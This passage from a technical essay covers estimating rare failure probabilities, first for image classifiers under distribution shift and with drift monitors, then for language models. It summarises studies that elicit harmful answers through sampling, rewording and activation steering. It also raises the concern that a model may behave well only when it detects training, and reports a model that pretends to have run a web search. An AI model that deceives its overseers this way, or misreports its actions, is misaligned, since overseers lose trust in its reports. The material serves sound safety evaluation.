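*DINOv3* gives results for the same fixed classifier on other image collections too.

| Test images | Error of the DINOv3 classifier |
|---|---|
| Art, toys and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 8.9% |
| Original validation images | 11.6% |
| Deliberately difficult photographs (ImageNet-A) | 13.1% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 18.6% |
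| Deliberately difficult photographs (ObjectNet) | 21.0% |
| Sketches | 28.7% |

Some of these collections cover only part of the 1,000 classes, so the rates don't rank the collections by difficulty. But each rate estimates the same model's failure probability under a different input distribution. A fixed model has one failure probability for each input distribution.

Philosophers call a general form of this difficulty the reference class problem. Any single event belongs to many classes, and its probability can depend on which class one uses. A person's chance of living to 80, for example, depends on whether one counts them among all adults, smokers, or smokers who run marathons. Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argues that the problem affects both the frequency interpretation of probability and its main rivals. He proposes treating conditional probability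 as the basic notion, so that every probability comes with its condition.

A classifier's failure probability is conditional on the population of inputs. The driving detector that Herd and colleagues tested missed 35 per cent of all people but 42 per cent of those on rainy nights. Someone a car with this detector meets on a rainy night belongs to both populations, and each figure is correct for its own. A figure for children on rainy nights might differ again. Narrowing the population to one exact image does not help, because a static model is always right or always wrong on that image. The failure probability is then 0 or 1, and nobody knows which until someone has labelled the image.

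The purpose of a failure probability can determine which population of images to use. If a safety objective applies to an average flight hour, the population is all the images the camera takes on the flights covered by the objective. A pilot who flies only to foggy airports will face a higher risk than the average, so a separate failure probability for fog would be more useful to that pilot.

A usable description of the population also has to include how people collected the images, how they filtered them and in what proportions they kept them. "Flickr photographs that most workers accept as examples of the class" is too broad, because it fits all three of the 2019 test sets, whose average accuracies differ by 14 points.

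### How far the failure probability can move

Let P be the input distribution in testing and Q the one in use. The total variation distance between them is

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of inputs. The inputs on which the model is wrong form one such set, F, and the failure probabilities are P(F) and Q(F). Therefore

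|λ_Q − λ_P| = |Q(F) − P(F)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

This assumes that each input keeps the same correct output. *OODBench* (2026) calls it covariate shift when the distribution of images changes but the distribution of labels for a given image does not.

For the five-input classifier at the start, the probabilities of the inputs differ between the two sites by 0.30, 0, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.09. Half the sum of these differences is 0.30, so the failure probability can change by at most 0.30. It actually changes by 0.20, from 0.05 to 0.25. If the classifier were wrong on C as well as on D and E, its failure probability would change by the full 0.30, from 0.15 to 0.45.

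The bound is of little practical use for strict targets. Even if a model never failed under P, the bound would guarantee a target of 10⁻⁴ only if the distributions differed by no more than 10⁻⁴. If the model's failure probability under P is already half the target, the distributions can differ by no more than 5 × 10⁻⁵. Weather that occurs on one day in 27 years, and never during testing, is enough to make them differ by 10⁻⁴, assuming the camera takes as many images on that day as on any other.

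Engineers also cannot easily verify that two distributions are this close. If a new kind of input makes up one image in 10,000, they need about 30,000 independent images for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. If they instead tested the model on about the same number of independent images from Q and saw no failures, they would have direct evidence, at 95 per cent confidence, that its failure probability under Q is below 10⁻⁴.

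### Reweighting old test results

When engineers know how the distribution has changed, they can often reuse the old test results. The formula is an identity:

λ_Q = Σ 1_f(x) Q(x) = Σ 1_f(x) [Q(x)/P(x)] P(x)

Each error in the old test has the weight Q(x)/P(x), the ratio of image x's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the old one. Testers of underwater vehicles use the same kind of weights when they oversample difficult images.

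For the move from site 1 to site 2, input D gets the weight 0.15/0.04 = 3.75 and input E gets 0.10/0.01 = 10. A test of 1,000 inputs at site 1 contains on average 40 errors on D and 10 on E. These counts give an estimate for site 2 of (40 × 3.75 + 10 × 10)/1,000 = 0.25, which is correct. The estimate is less precise than one from a new test at site 2, because a few rare errors contribute much of the total. Its standard error is 0.039, compared with 0.014 for 1,000 inputs collected at site 2, so reweighting needs eight times as many inputs for the same precision.

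The method fails for inputs that never occur in the old distribution. Suppose 5 per cent of the inputs at a third site are of a new kind, G, and the classifier gets all of them wrong. P(G) is zero, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero. The test contains no inputs of kind G, so the estimate is 0.05 too low, however large the test is.

The engineers can detect the omission by averaging the weights over all test inputs, whether classified correctly or not. The average is close to 1 if the test covers everything that occurs in use, and about 0.95 if it leaves out G. But this check works only if the engineers know the new distribution well enough to have included G in their description of it.

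For photographs, engineers reweight by a feature such as weather or time of day. This is correct if the classifier fails equally often on images with the same feature value, such as fog, from the old and the new site. Errors in measuring the feature also affect the result. When Engstrom and colleagues reweighted by selection frequency, noise in that measurement made a difference of about two points, even with 40 workers per image.

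### When only the class frequency changes

The simplest change is in how often each class occurs. Suppose a detector misses 5 per cent of the objects it should find and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the other images. If a share π of images contains the object, the failure probability is

λ = 0.05π + 0.01(1 − π) = 0.01 + 0.04π

| Share of images with the object | Failure probability | Share of alarms that are correct |
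|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0104 | 49% |
| 10% | 0.014 | 91% |
| 50% | 0.03 | 99% |

The failure probability nearly triples from the first row to the last, although the detector is no worse at recognising either kind of image. Its alarms also become much more reliable, because true alarms far outnumber false ones in the last row.

The total variation distance between the first and last distributions is 0.49, but the failure probability changes by only 0.0196. The general bound is 25 times the actual change because it must hold even if the detector fails on every image that has become more common.

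Reporting the miss and false alarm probabilities separately lets others calculate the failure probability for any share of positive images, as long as the objects look the same as before.

### Stability over time

The failure probability can be read as a frequency only if the share of wrong outputs converges as the run continues indefinitely. It may not converge if the inputs keep changing. Suppose the five-input classifier alternates between the two sites, and each stay is twice as long as the one before. By the end of each long stay at site 2, the classifier has spent about two thirds of its time there, and its overall error rate is about 0.18. By the end of the next stay at site 1, the rate is back to about 0.12. It keeps swinging between these values and never converges.

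Regular alternation between sites is less of a problem. If the classifier is used at site 1 every summer and at site 2 every winter, with equal numbers of inputs, the overall failure rate approaches 0.15. But the failure probability is 0.05 in summer and 0.25 in winter, so the average does not apply to any single month.

Engineers try to ensure stability by specifying an operational design domain and an exposure period. The domain limits which inputs may occur, for example by excluding snow. The exposure period is the time over which the average applies, such as a four-hour flight or a year of operation. It should include full cycles of the relevant conditions, so a test run only in July cannot represent a whole year.

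A domain specifies which conditions are permitted but not how often each occurs. If it allows both day and night, the detector that misses 2 per cent of pedestrians by day and 20 per cent by night can have any average miss rate between those values, depending on the mix. If engineers require the detector to meet its target in each condition separately, its average will meet the target for any mix, as long as the conditions cover the whole domain and the miss rate within each one stays the same.

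Over longer periods, the objects themselves change. Recht and colleagues used only Flickr images from about the same years as the originals because objects such as cars and mobile phones had changed considerably over a decade. Volkov and colleagues note that some ImageNet images from 2012 may no longer represent their classes. Describing the domain as "daylight photographs of mobile phones" would not reveal this change.

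### What drift monitors can detect

A drift monitor compares the inputs a system receives in use with those from training. Its main advantage is that it needs no labels. The 2020 paper *SafeML* describes a monitor that collects recent inputs and measures their distance from the training data. The system keeps using the classifier if the distance is small, and switches to another method or asks a person to take over if it is large.

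One of the distances in *SafeML* is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. For a single measured feature, such as brightness, it is

D = max_t |F_train(t) − F_use(t)|

where F(t) is the share of inputs with a value of at most t. Such a monitor can reliably detect a large change in a feature it measures, such as a camera that has become much darker.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies the approach to simulated vehicles that follow a lead vehicle and read speed limits from traffic signs. Its monitor uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that the values of one distribution must be moved to obtain the other. For each of the three colour channels, the monitor estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance at least as large as the one observed.

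Under the paper's formula, the monitor flags an image if this probability is 0.01 or less in any channel, and the vehicle then falls back to a simpler form of cruise control. One sentence in the paper contradicts the formula by requiring all three channels to deviate. If the estimated probabilities are accurate, a monitor using the formula would wrongly flag between 1 and 3 per cent of ordinary images.

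Small changes are much harder to detect. With n independent readings of a feature whose training distribution is known exactly, chance alone produces a D of up to about 1.36/√n in 95 per cent of cases. This limit is about 0.043 for 1,000 readings, and lowering it to 10⁻⁴ would take about 185 million.

A monitor that examines each feature separately can also miss a large change. Suppose inputs have two features, each equal to 0 or 1, and a classifier is wrong exactly when they differ. They differ in 1 per cent of inputs in training and 99 per cent in use, so the failure probability rises from 0.01 to 0.99. If each feature equals 1 in half of the inputs in both settings, its own distribution has not changed, so D is zero for both features.

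The distance between the training images and new images can be large even when the classifier has not become worse. If all images become slightly brighter and the classifier handles them well, a monitor that measures this distance raises an alarm for a harmless change. Estimating accuracy from distance is therefore risky. On one artificial dataset in *SafeML*, a linear classifier averaged 59 per cent accuracy, while five distance-based estimates of its accuracy were between 76 and 99 per cent.

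A monitor that checks only inputs cannot detect a change in the correct outputs, so detecting one requires new labels. For example, if the users of a spam filter start to regard a newsletter as spam, the messages look the same as before, but the filter's answer is now wrong.

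## Rare outputs of language models: when failures are too infrequent to sample

A language model answers a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one of them becomes the next token in the answer. Most prompts have no single correct answer, so failure can't simply mean a wrong answer. Engineers can instead choose any yes-or-no property of the output, such as "contains an insult" or "gives instructions for making a weapon", and count every output with that property as a failure.

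### The sum for random outputs

If the model always outputs the most probable token, the same prompt x always gets the same answer M(x). Let C(o) be 1 if the output o has the unwanted property and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is then

λ = Σ C(M(x)) Pr(x)

where Pr(x) is the probability of the prompt x. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave the first formal statement of how to estimate this quantity for a language model when it is too small for random sampling. They call the problem low probability estimation.

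Chat services usually choose tokens at random, in line with the probabilities that the model computes. The same prompt can then get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next, so a probability between 0 and 1 replaces the indicator:

λ = Σ Pr(x) p(x), with p(x) = Σ_o C(o) Pr(o | x)

The second sum runs over all possible outputs o. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), calls p(x) the elicitation probability of the prompt. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same sum over completions. The formula resembles the one for inputs with several correct labels, except that the model's answer now varies between runs.

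Suppose one prompt in 1,000 asks for something dangerous, and the model complies with one such prompt in 10,000. Then λ = 0.001 × 0.0001 = 10⁻⁷, and a billion queries lead to 100 failures on average. If the queries are independent, the number will usually be between 80 and 120. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, the same λ would mean about 250 failures a day.

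By the rule for reactor software, showing that λ is below 10⁻⁷ would take about 30 million random prompts without a failure. If even one failure in a billion queries would be a catastrophe, λ has to be below about 10⁻¹¹ to keep the chance of any failure across those queries under 1 per cent.

### Why plain sampling returns zero

Wu and Hilton tested estimation methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. A model failed if it output one particular target token. They defined eight input distributions exactly, each of which draws the variable tokens of a prompt independently. One distribution produces random hexadecimal characters, another strings together English words according to their frequency, and a third puts random capitals after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". Anyone can therefore calculate Pr(x) for any prompt, whereas engineers of underwater vehicles have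 to estimate the probability of an input.

For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton ran about 4.3 billion random prompts to obtain reference values. They then picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and gave each method only 65,536 runs of the model.

In 65,536 samples, a token with probability 10⁻⁷ has a 0.7 per cent chance of appearing. Plain sampling therefore nearly always gives an estimate of zero, as it would for a probability of 10⁻²⁰. If the token does appear once, the estimate is 1/65,536, which is about 150 times too high. The reference values are also rough for the rarest tokens, because a token with probability 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

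### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws prompts from a different distribution Q, under which failures are more common. It then weights each failure by Pr(x)/Q(x), as when reweighting old test results for a new site.

Suppose a model outputs the target only when token A is in one position and token B in another, and each independently has a probability of one in 10,000. The failure probability is 10⁻⁸. If testers raise both probabilities to one half, a quarter of their prompts cause a failure, and they weight each failure by (0.0001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁸. The estimate averages 0.25 × 4 × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁻⁸, the true value, and with 100 prompts its standard error is about 17 per cent of that value.

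The testers have to know which tokens to favour. If another pair, C and D, causes the target output just as often, the true probability is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. But that pair appears in only about one prompt in 400 million under the new distribution, so the testers will almost certainly miss it and report 10⁻⁸. Importance sampling is correct on average, but a typical run can underestimate the probability with no visible sign of the error.

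Wu and Hilton use two methods to find prompts that favour the target output. The first measures how much each token in each position raises the target's score, then samples the helpful tokens more often, treating each position separately. The second takes a random walk through the space of prompts, changing one token at a time and spending more time where the target's score is high, so it can find tokens that only work in combination. The random walk did better on larger models, and the simpler first method did better on smaller ones.

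### Extrapolating from activations

Searching for failures is sometimes hopeless. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a code that nobody can feasibly trace back to its input. Finding a prompt that produces a particular code is infeasible, but estimating that code's probability is easy because the codes behave like random numbers.

Activation extrapolation tries to estimate such probabilities without finding a failure. Activations are the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. The main method, quadratic logit decomposition, works as follows:

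1. Run the model on n random prompts and record the activations just before the final step.
2. Split each set of activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the prompts.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial sets of activations.
4. Calculate the share of these sets for which the model would output the target token.

With 65,536 prompts, there are about 4.3 billion combinations. Suppose the target needs an unusually large value in both parts, and each occurs in one prompt in 10,000. The sample then contains about 6.6 large values of each kind but probably no prompt with both. About 43 of the combinations have both, so the estimate is 43/4.3 billion = 10⁻⁸.

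This estimate is correct only if the parts are independent. Two quantities can be uncorrelated overall and still take extreme values together. In the example, if the large values always coincided, the true probability would be 10⁻⁴, or 10,000 times the estimate.

Both forms of importance sampling beat this method in Wu and Hilton's tests. A simpler extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. The comparison used a loss that punishes underestimates more than overestimates. For a true probability p and an estimate q, it is

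p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. An estimate of zero would have infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's outputs with a curve fitted to known true values. A developer could not do this in practice, because the true values are what the methods are meant to estimate.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced that loss with one that stays finite when the estimate is zero. They found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tends to overestimate. Their own method applies multilevel splitting to activations. It keeps the activations closest to producing the target, varies them, and repeats both steps until some produce it. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues had already applied multilevel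 splitting to the inputs of computer vision models in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2019).

When underestimates and overestimates are about equally bad, this method did better than the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally well on the two-layer model. When underestimates are much worse, the older recombination method could do better because it errs toward overestimates. An engineer therefore has to decide which error is worse before choosing an estimator.

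### Rare answers to a single prompt

These experiments all concern rare prompts and a deterministic model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead estimated p(x) for individual prompts to which a model's answers vary. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

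| Model | One answer, most probable tokens | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another model judged which answers were harmful, and its mistakes could inflate the figures in the last column. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63 per cent of requests that never produce a harmful answer would appear to produce one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

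One method estimates p(x), the probability of a harmful answer to prompt x, with fewer samples by using an unsafe version of the model. Adding a fixed vector to the model's activations creates this version, which refuses less often. The method samples answers from the unsafe version and weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

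Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², while the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised it to 1.5 × 10⁻³. The lower estimate is uncertain because 10,000 direct samples cannot confirm a probability that small. Direct sampling did confirm that the riskiest rewordings produce harmful answers after fewer samples.

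Liu and colleagues use the original model, not the unsafe version, to generate many answers in parallel, and give each an equal weight. At intervals they group the unfinished answers by the model's activations, copy those in sparsely filled groups and discard some from crowded ones. They adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total. The final estimate is the total weight of the harmful answers. Because the samples come from the original model, testers can reuse them if they later broaden the definition of harm.

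The gain in precision was modest. For one story prompt with a failure probability of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, the best version was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, and its estimates still varied by more than the probability itself. It is uncertain whether this version is more accurate than two rival methods. Its average over 40 runs was closer to the reference value than theirs, but that average has a standard error of about 25 per cent, and the reference value is based on only about 13 failures.

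### Forecasting from a small set of queries

Accurate estimates for a thousand prompts do not reveal the risk of the worst prompt among a million. Jones and colleagues extrapolate it from the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test. They define the score of a prompt as

ψ = −ln(−ln p(x))

which rises as p(x) rises. Let Q(n) be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the scores in the upper tail satisfy

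ln(1/n) = aQ(n) + b

for some constants a and b. Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n. This means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the highest expected p(x) is 10⁻⁸ among 100 queries and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent has then shrunk by a quarter, and the forecast continues the pattern.

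| Number of queries | Highest expected p(x) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁸ | test |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | test |
| 10,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | forecast |
| 100,000 | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | forecast |

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most tests, p(x) was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but excludes every other wording.

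The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. Their average error was about 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50, compared with 2.4 orders for a method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72 per cent and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent must be off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for the bell-curve method.

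In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues measured p(x) by sampling answers and checking them for a key term. The average error for the highest risk was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. None of the experiments extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from 1,000 test queries to a billion would span six orders of magnitude, and the ten highest scores may not be enough to determine whether the line stays straight that far.

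Angell and colleagues also forecast the highest risk on unseen requests, using 30 per cent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the other 70 per cent. The forecasts were accurate, but the test was easy because the requests were 25 versions each of 309 originals, divided at random. For nearly every unseen request, the 30 per cent used to make the forecasts included another version of the same original.

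### Estimates from recorded conversations

OpenAI has used real traffic to estimate failure rates before releasing a model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take recorded ChatGPT conversations with an older model, remove the last answer and have the new model write another. They use the share of new answers with a given fault to predict how often it will occur after release. OpenAI explains that tests that use deliberately difficult prompts can be less informative about this rate.

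The study covers about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and 20 kinds of fault, which another model graded. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

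Overall, assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well as the simulation. But the simulation did better for 8 of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues traced the largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated software environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been about a factor of 2.5, including the effect of using conversations with the older model. So for these faults and this pair of models, ordinary users did not change their prompts enough to make the older conversations useless.

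The method cannot detect failures as rare as those discussed above. The researchers aimed to detect new faults that occur in about 3 of 100,000 answers, a rate 300 times as high as 10⁻⁷. They note that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. They suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, as was done with the underwater vehicle images that the classifier was unsure about.

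### When people choose prompts in response to the model

The definition assumes that the input distribution does not depend on the model. This assumption fails for a language model when people read its answers and adapt their prompts. It holds for a pedestrian detector because pedestrians do not change how they dress in response to the detector's weaknesses.

The simplest adaptation is to send the same prompt again. If p(x) is 10⁻⁴, a user who sends the prompt 10,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure. The failure probability per query is still 10⁻⁴, but the probability per user is thousands of times higher, much as a pedestrian detector has different miss rates per frame and per person.

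Retrying also changes the mix of prompts. Suppose one model fails by complying with a certain kind of request half the time, and another does so 1 per cent of the time. If users retry until they succeed, every user succeeds with both models, after an average of 2 attempts with the first and 100 with the second. If users give up after 10 attempts, nearly all succeed with the first model and about 10 per cent with the second.

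Attackers go further and choose prompts because the model fails on them. For a model M, the sum becomes

λ_M = Σ Pr_M(x) p_M(x)

where the prompt probabilities also depend on the model. Suppose ordinary prompts give a λ of 10⁻⁷, and one query in a million comes from attackers whose prompt works half the time. They add 5 × 10⁻⁷ and raise the total sixfold. If the developer blocks that prompt, a calculation with the old distribution predicts a return to 10⁻⁷. But if the attackers find another prompt that works 10 per cent of the time, the total is 2 × 10⁻⁷. This is more than an ordinary distribution shift, because the repair itself caused the change.

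One could restore a fixed distribution by treating a whole conversation as one trial and specifying how the user chooses each prompt after reading the previous answer. Angell and colleagues propose a simulated user for this purpose. The resulting failure probability applies to the model together with that user and does not cover attackers who invent a new strategy. Jones and colleagues likewise limit their forecasts to adversaries who do not adapt.

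### The average and the worst case

A safety target can limit the average failure probability λ or the highest failure probability p(x) on any prompt. Suppose one model fails with probability 10⁻⁷ on every prompt, and another always fails on one ten-millionth of prompts and never on the rest. Both have a λ of 10⁻⁷. An attacker gains nothing by choosing prompts for the first model, but after finding one bad prompt for the second, can make it fail every time.

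The average is useful because it determines the expected number of failures, which developers can compare with a limit on total harm. The worst case ignores how often a prompt occurs. Jones and colleagues point out that a deliberate search can find failures too rare to come up in use and can also miss failures that do come up. A search that finds nothing therefore does not prove that the worst case is acceptable.

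The argument for considering the worst case is that attackers and changed conditions can make a rare prompt common. Wu and Hilton add the more speculative concern that a model might recognise when it is in training and behave well only then. An average over training prompts would not reveal this. They suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every prompt the model could receive in use, and defining catastrophe so strictly that a model could not cause one by accident.

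Such a distribution connects the two targets. No term in the sum for λ is negative, so for every prompt

p(x) ≤ λ/Pr(x)

If λ is 10⁻⁷ and a prompt makes up one in 10,000 queries, the model's probability of failing on that prompt is at most 0.001. For a prompt that makes up one in 10 million queries or fewer, the bound is 1 or more, so the model could fail on it every time. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 10¹⁴⁰ different prompts of 30 tokens. If all were equally likely, showing that no prompt always fails would require showing that λ is below about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Wu and Hilton could check their estimates only down to 10⁻⁹.

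For misuse, it is more practical to estimate the highest p(x) that an attacker can find in a given number of attempts. Jones and colleagues forecast this maximum for attackers who draw their prompts from a known distribution. The number of attempts must include those of everyone who shares results, since 1,000 people making 1,000 attempts each can search as many prompts as one person making a million.
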